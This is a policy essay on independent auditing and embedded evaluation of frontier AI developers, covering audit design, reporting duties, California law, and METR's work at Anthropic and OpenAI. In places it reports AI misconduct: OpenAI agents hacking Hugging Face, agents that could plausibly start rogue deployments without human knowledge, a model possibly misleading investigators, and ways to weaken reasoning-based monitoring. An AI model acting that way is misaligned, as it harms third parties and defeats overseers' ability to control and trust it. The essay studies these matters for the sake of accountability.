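The company also has to find a competent auditor, and no existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never run a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. The company could hire one of each, but staff may then be unsure who is responsible for what.

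Next, someone has to turn the framework's promises into things an auditor can check. A safety case is the structured argument that a model is safe enough, and a developer might promise to keep it accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this example into five "controls", such as naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls for each promise.

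Suppose the invented company's promise to test models before internal use also has five controls, one of which is running all 12 biological tests. An auditor who picks two controls at random has a 40% chance of picking the broken one if the team broke only one, and a 70% chance of picking at least one if it broke two. Random sampling is better at catching general sloppiness than a single serious lapse, so a sensible auditor would always test the few controls that matter most.

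What the auditor finds also depends on the evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four tiers:

- structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails;
- operational evidence, which comes from interviewing staff and watching them work;
- technical evidence, such as evaluation results, system logs and the auditor's own tests.

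At the invented company, the organisation chart names a manager responsible for testing, and that manager signed the approval form. An auditor who checked only these documents would probably find nothing wrong. A tester might mention the shortcut in an interview, and the logs would show six test runs instead of 12. In the cheapest option that Homewood and colleagues describe, the review uses only structural evidence, and the company then announces that it took place. Here, that announcement would reassure the public even though the company had broken its promise.

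Companies have a security reason to limit access to the deeper tiers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. On-site reading rooms and a log of every file the auditor opens reduce the risk, but they slow the audit.

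In interviews, some employees tell reviewers about problems they never raised with senior management. Others hold back for the same reasons that keep them from reporting, or because they don't want to delay a release that will raise the value of everyone's stock. They may also think their confidentiality agreement covers conversations with the auditor. The company can remove this doubt by telling staff in writing what they may say. Interviewing all five members of the testing team in private would make it harder for a manager to guess who talked.

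The auditor then grades each commitment, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Some commitments are too vague to grade, and the auditor can only report this. Most wrong grades will probably favour the company, because auditors want to keep large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor who loses one may have trouble replacing it. Concern for reputation discourages lenient grading, but only if outsiders can eventually learn that an audit was bad.

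### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, make fewer assumptions that the company is telling the truth, and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

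A first-level auditor might test the model, find it harmless and never learn that the company's own team had skipped half its tests. A second-level auditor who looked at governance records and interviewed staff would have a good chance of finding out. But even a second-level audit doesn't rule out deception, so a company that forged its logs might still pass.

Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine occasional deep audits with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

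### The client, the regulator and the public

The law or a contract can require an auditor to report a breach to the client, to a regulator, or to the public. An auditor may have one of these duties without the others.

Auditors' standard practice is to tell the client what they find. That may be enough if one manager skipped tests without the board's knowledge, since the directors can then order the team to finish them. It achieves little if the directors approved skipping the tests.

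A duty to tell the regulator is meant for that second case. A public report also reaches customers, investors and rival developers, but it has to leave out details that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. For voluntary reviews, Homewood and colleagues would let the company choose whether to disclose nothing, only that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

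The main argument against a duty to tell the regulator is that people will hide more from the auditor. Homewood and colleagues expect confidential reviews to be more open and collaborative. But the loss of openness would have to be huge to leave the regulator worse informed. Suppose auditors find 80% of breaches when their reports are confidential, and 10% of those findings still reach the regulator. The regulator then learns of 8% of all breaches. If a duty to report raised the share passed on to 90%, the regulator would still learn of more breaches unless auditors began to miss over 91% of them.

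These figures are invented, and they leave out the breaches that a company fixes quietly after a private audit. If secrecy leads to many such fixes, a duty to report everything could make models less safe, even though the regulator would know more. This is a good reason to give the company a chance to fix a breach before the auditor must report it to the regulator, as American law does for financial audits.

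### Section 10A: the company first, then the regulator

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, covers auditors of companies that sell securities to the public. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the steps:

1. An auditor who learns that the company has probably broken a law tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
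2. The auditor reports to the full board if the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.
3. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. An auditor who resigns must still send it.

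The SEC should hear about the auditor's report within two business days after the board receives it, whether or not the company cooperates. The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports to the SEC. The SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send one.

Very few cases get this far. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total, including those that companies filed themselves. Reports were even rarer in the early years. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found only six up to December 1999 in its *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*.

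According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), the SEC had received 29 reports by May 2003 and said it investigated all of them. It had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It closed the other 11 cases without formal action, in some instances because the company had corrected the problem. The SEC's response, the last link in the four-link chain, was therefore strong, and the weakness was in an earlier link.

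The low number of reports may have an innocent explanation. The accountants' professional body told GAO that most companies act once their auditor raises a problem, so the conditions for a report to the SEC are seldom met. The SEC says that the threat of a report gives auditors leverage over management. If so, Section 10A may prevent a lot of harm even though it produces almost no reports.

But some auditors stayed silent when they should have reported problems. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four Section 10A reports it had received. It was also handling around 140 accounting and auditing cases a year but receiving only about seven reports a year, so it learned of most accounting problems in other ways. The gap doesn't measure how many reports were missing, because many of those cases would not have met the conditions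 for a report.

One of those ways is a check on the auditors themselves. At the time of GAO's study, a company whose auditor resigned or was dismissed had five business days to disclose this publicly, along with any recent disagreement over the accounts. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in its 2002 financial year and reviewed them all, partly to look for cases in which somebody should have filed a Section 10A report.

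Section 10A would probably not bring the skipped tests to the SEC's attention, even at a listed company. An auditor who came across them would have to tell management, because breaking SB 53 is an illegal act. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, which few accountants would call material. A version for AI would need a test other than financial materiality, such as whether the breach concerned a promise about catastrophic risk. It would also need a deadline for the company to fix the breach. Section 10A requires only "timely" action, which is too loose when staff are already using the model.

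### The Gujarat experiment

A duty to report is useless if the auditor's report is false. The best evidence on how to prevent false reports comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator. An auditor who cheated could, in theory, lose the right to do audits. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

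The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
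- **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made repeat checks at plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have preferred to invent a narrow pass, which would attract less attention than a very clean result.

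Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The drop in false reports is therefore unlikely to be just the result of the new system attracting more honest firms.

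Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

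The experiment doesn't show which parts of the package were effective, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Non-experimental evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. With repeat checks alone, for instance, an auditor who wants to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. About 30% of plants in the new system still failed to submit an audit in each of the two years, much as before.

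Pollution is also easier to check than compliance with a safety framework. An engineer can check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. A second AI auditor could count the test runs in a log or repeat a test on a stored copy of the model, but might honestly disagree with the first auditor about whether the safeguards were "adequate".

### What the law asks of AI auditors

SB 53 doesn't require anyone independent to check whether a developer follows its framework, so it gives no auditor a duty to report. California added two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither changes this.

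AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which very probably includes an audit of a framework that SB 53 makes binding.

Registered auditors must be independent of the client. They may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but under the final version they can start the day after it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

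The auditor has to give the client a report that describes any deficiencies, whether the client kept to its internal safety standards, and what the auditor was unable to examine. AB 1405 neither requires nor forbids the auditor to tell the state or the public what it found. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* summarises a 2025 version that limited what auditors could disclose about their clients, but that clause is missing from the final text. Whether an auditor may disclose its findings will therefore depend on its contract with the client, which will probably require confidentiality.

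If an audit finds the skipped tests, an employee of the developer could still report the finding to the authorities. A researcher who has read the auditor's report has much better grounds for "reasonable cause" than one who only heard about the tests in conversation. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years, so they should still exist if the attorney general investigates later. But this route depends on someone at the company taking the risk of reporting.

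California will also depend on reports to supervise the auditors. AB 1405 lets the state investigate an auditor after someone alleges a violation, and remove it from the register if the auditor is found guilty, but doesn't provide for routine inspections. The client is unlikely to complain that an audit was too lenient, so the state will have to rely on the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects if they report that their employer broke it.

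The other law, SB 813, lets the state recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a recognised body may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The body must report each year to the state and the legislature about its own methods, funding and governance. The law does not require it to report a client's violations.

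Developers don't have to use these bodies, and Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An early version gave developers a strong incentive to take part, because a certificate would have created a presumption in court that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final version, an audit is merely relevant evidence if someone sues over harm, so developers have less reason to volunteer, but also less to gain from looking for a body that certifies easily.

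Compared with Gujarat, California has tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and left the basic commercial relationship alone.

| Feature | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Audits under the two California laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, though a recognised body's fee can't depend on the result |
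| Repeat checks | 20% of readings | No requirement |
| Pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | No |
| Who must receive the report | The plant and the regulator | The developer |

Brundage and colleagues go further and call for a body with power over auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

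Gujarat's repeat checks would need some adjustment for AI audits. At a 20% recheck rate, an auditor there who invented ten readings faced an 89% chance that an engineer would repeat at least one of them, if the checks were independent (1 − 0.8^10). An AI auditor might write only one report a year, on one developer, and at the same rate a false report would have an 80% chance of not being rechecked. But there are so few developers that a regulator could recheck part of every audit.

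Illinois goes further than California by requiring yearly audits of large developers from 2028. An employee can report a missing audit without judging any science, because whether the company commissioned one is a simple fact. New York has no such requirement.

The draft federal Great American AI Act would require audits twice a year. If a breach is equally likely to happen on any day, the average wait until the next audit falls from six months with yearly audits to three months with half-yearly ones. Staff could still use an untested model for weeks before an auditor arrived. The Illinois requirement might never take effect if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state audit rules. Compulsory or more frequent audits inform the regulator only if the law also says who receives the results.

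### What METR could publish

METR has already tried to report on several developers at once. Its earlier work with developers was much more limited. It has said nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it tested those models under a confidentiality agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found.

The terms were better for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR was assessing a risk, not compliance with a framework. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly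 could start a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, so the companies controlled much of the evidence that readers could see. METR then wrote the public report and decided its conclusions without needing the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

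Companies could also have METR remove or anonymise information about them. METR promised to mention this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says it removed some interesting supporting details without specifically noting it. Readers therefore can't check the overall conclusion, and can trust it about as much as they trust METR's judgement.

The most serious limit of METR's pilot was that any company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, at any point before the company approved the use of its information. If six companies joined such a project and the two with serious problems withdrew, the published report would describe only the other four, and readers would not know that any had left. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot.

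METR is unusually frank that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced both the right to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most of this is reasonable for a voluntary pilot. But an auditor who worked this way could warn the public about the industry and still struggle to say that a named company had skipped its tests.

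METR says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. The easiest improvement would be to require companies to announce when an assessor withdraws and disclose any disagreement behind the departure, as a rule for financial auditors did. Regulators would then know where to look, and companies would not have to reveal trade secrets.

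## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator has a desk, a company laptop and a login, and stays long enough to see ordinary work, whereas an auditor who comes once a year sees the company mostly through documents its staff have prepared for the visit. Governments similarly station inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and large banks, but an embedded evaluator is there because the company agreed to it.

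The idea spread quickly in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in a September essay, and OpenAI promised something similar.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to the Reuters story on CNA. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

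METR had weaker rights in its pilot that spring, when each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. But the exclusion of model architecture could still matter, because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A new design that let a model do more of its reasoning internally would weaken that check, and METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

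METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

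SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

If the invented company that skipped half of its biological-weapons tests used the same tiers, the evaluator best able to understand the lapse would have the least access and would need the company's permission to publish. The third-tier team might come across the skipped tests but might not be looking for them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research, none of which covers a missed biological test.

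Employees could tell the outside evaluators about their concerns. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, says Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Mentioning a worry to an evaluator who works nearby is much easier than filing a report. It may also carry less legal protection, since California protects reports only to certain recipients, and an evaluator employed by METR is arguably not one of them. An employee who talked to METR would be relying mainly on the company's encouragement.

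### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position, at least towards some evaluators.

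Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when they came from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This gives evaluators less than Anthropic has granted METR, because a reader would learn that something was missing but not whether the evaluator thought it should have stayed in.

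The contracts may matter more than these statements. Reuters saw a contract of a kind the labs already use. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers most of what an evaluator learns on the premises, the clause effectively lets the company veto publication of the evaluator's findings.

The companies say they fear that embedded staff will carry secrets to rivals, and this fear has some basis. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR restricts most logins to approved devices and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

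Two further precautions were under discussion in October. One would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would be burdensome in such a small field, and it would make it harder to notice that one company's practices were worse than another's. The other would have lab employees watch the evaluators, which would do more damage because a tester is unlikely to mention skipped tests while a company representative is in the room.

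METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms, as reported, largely meet the request on redactions but don't guarantee private interviews or set a deadline for publication. Without a deadline, a company that can't block a finding may still be able to argue over redactions until the model is obsolete.

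Among the projects METR lists, the closest OpenAI has come since then is an exercise published on 22 October. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The work was useful, but it was a temporary visit with a set task.

### Accenture and the conflict-of-interest objection

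The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

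In September, a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses, which would seem to rule out Accenture.

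This objection goes beyond the usual worry about clients who pay their auditors. An evaluator who offends a client may lose a fee of known size, but Accenture could also lose a much larger commercial relationship, and readers of its reports could not tell how much that risk influenced it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agrees that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. In October, Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty also has less freedom than METR to show its independence.

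METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse payment. But it accepts free access to models, and it can't do this work without the companies' cooperation.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example of outside evaluators' access to an AI company is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that access in detail.

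The parties reached an agreement on 29 July, and three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, started work at OpenAI that evening. They expected to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, for six days in all. They published on 26 August.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Related events before and after it were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, though a "yes" would also shift some attention away from the models.

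For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In their drafts, they pointed out the gaps in this set. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had little more than a fifth of those transcripts.

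The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's July proposal for what a thorough investigation would need. The terms at OpenAI fell short of what METR had proposed.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
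| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search the training data | None, since how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they had AI agents look for patterns. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. Because the investigation was so large, METR depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the models needed to analyze it.

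OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work but could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

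### How concern about access affected the report

METR also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR says it was aware that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, thinks the arrangement itself creates the problem. Labs control the access that evaluators depend on, she told Reuters, and evaluators know they give something up in return, even if nobody says so.

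In its defence, METR says that it stands by its substantive claims despite these trade-offs, that it wants to make companies less reluctant to share information about incidents, and that OpenAI was very forthcoming. The history of the visits supports this defence to some extent. OpenAI had no obligation to invite the investigators back, and they got most of the transcripts because it did. If the first draft had been more hostile, OpenAI might have ended their access.

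A reader can't tell which sentences METR softened, or by how much. Emphasis and tone matter in a long technical report because most people will read only the opening pages. METR deserves credit for admitting the pressure, but readers still can't correct for it. Depositing the unedited draft with a government body would help because someone could compare the two versions, though the company would have to trust that body with its secrets.

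### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
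2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

An embedded evaluator could provide the third layer. The accord between Trump and AI leaders is unlikely to make such evaluators tougher, because it is voluntary. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

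It was still a change of direction, because administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

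The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

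Oddly, these dates let a company hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Outsiders can at least easily verify that a company has hired an auditor, and a company that misses the December date will have to explain why to reporters. But if the auditor then finds skipped tests, the finding goes only to the company's own board under the accord.

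### Inspectors at nuclear plants and examiners in banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent staff inside the largest banks. Nuclear power is an even closer match on access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, generally at least two per site. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires operators to give inspectors free office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

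METR's legal position at Anthropic is very different from that of NRC inspectors at a nuclear plant, although their access looks similar on paper. A plant operator can't send the inspectors home, and the NRC can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a federal crime. METR has no power to demand answers, though a company that lied to it about catastrophic risk might breach SB 53's ban on false statements.

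| | METR at Anthropic | NRC resident inspectors | OCC examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Six | Usually at least two per site | About 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 |
| Basis of access | Agreement with the company | Federal regulation | Federal statute |
| Power to compel answers | None | Through the NRC | Yes, under oath |
| Who acts on findings | The company, or the public | The NRC | The OCC |
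| Normal limit on a posting | None reported | Seven years | About five years for the lead examiner |

Regulators rotate inspectors because people who work alongside a company's staff for years tend to adopt the staff's views. The clearest evidence comes from *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. This is what we would expect if familiarity makes auditors lenient, though the factories might also have improved between visits.

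Examiners can also grow close to the firms they supervise long before a five-year rotation moves them. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks, and one person he interviewed said they had seen it take hold within their first three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, later said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

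With legal powers, METR wouldn't have to worry about being invited back, but its staff could still come to like and trust the company employees they work beside. That risk may be higher in AI safety than in banking, since evaluators and company researchers often share a professional community and might hope to work for one another. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. A similar rule for embedded evaluators would be an easy precaution, and a company could write it into the contract.

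Inspectors can also miss a problem without being too friendly with the company. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO found that NRC inspectors had known about the acid deposits but had not understood what they meant. They failed at the second link in the chain from breach to response, which is recognising the problem.

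### What six people can cover

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will use most of their capacity to keep up with internal documents. He argues that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners undermines its case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners.

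Relative to headcount, Anthropic compares better with JPMorgan than he suggests. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012. Counting only the OCC's 65 examiners, that was about one examiner for every 4,000 employees. Anthropic would need 24,000 staff to be as thinly covered, far more than it has. The 65 examiners also didn't prevent the bank from losing more than $6 billion on derivatives trades that year. A Senate inquiry found that the OCC had failed to follow up when the bank's own reports showed the traders breaking their risk limits.

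Headcount is a poor measure at an AI company, however, because AI agents produce so much of the activity. METR described most of the transcripts at OpenAI as very long, often many millions of tokens (word fragments). Even if each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about 975 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words. At that rate, six people would need 1,354 working days, or more than five years, to read the records of an incident that lasted about a week.

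Six people therefore have to either read with AI's help, which brings the errors that METR found, or choose a few things to examine closely. METR has mostly done the second at Anthropic. It published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, one on 20 October and the other on 5 November, and has also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. A team of six can evidently test a company's main arguments about risk, but it can't watch everything the company does, and it could easily miss a skipped test that nobody has made an argument about.

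The team's coverage would improve most if employees told evaluators where to look. For example, once a tester has mentioned which log to open, one evaluator can take an afternoon to compare the six test runs it shows with the 12 the company promised in its framework.

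## How breaches at AI companies have come to light

An embedded evaluator who needs a tester to point out the right log relies on that tester to speak up. In the known cases from 2025 and 2026, victims, watchdog groups and the companies themselves revealed most of the problems. Employees rarely spoke first and mainly added details later.

### Alleged breaches and confirmed incidents

As of early December 2026, no court or authority appears to have publicly found that a frontier developer broke its safety framework or a frontier AI law. The table separates alleged breaches, where outsiders say a company broke a particular rule, from confirmed incidents, where something went wrong but nobody has shown that the company broke a safety rule. An incident may still be illegal on other grounds. For example, California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack.

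| Status | What happened | Who noticed first | Time until an authority or the public knew | Part played by an insider or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach | xAI released a model in 2025 that lied more often than its framework allowed | Outside analysts | Unclear | None known |
| Alleged breach | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, apparently without safeguards its framework required | The Midas Project, a watchdog | Five days or less | None known |
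| Alleged breach | An OpenAI model may have reached the danger level at which the company had promised to halt development | Outside experts, in July 2026 | Four days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face hack | None known |
| Alleged breach | OpenAI made three releases between June and September 2026 without the risk tiers described in its framework | The Midas Project | Up to about three months | None known |
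| Incident | OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Hugging Face | Five days, and ten until OpenAI admitted responsibility | Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had missed the hack; METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards |
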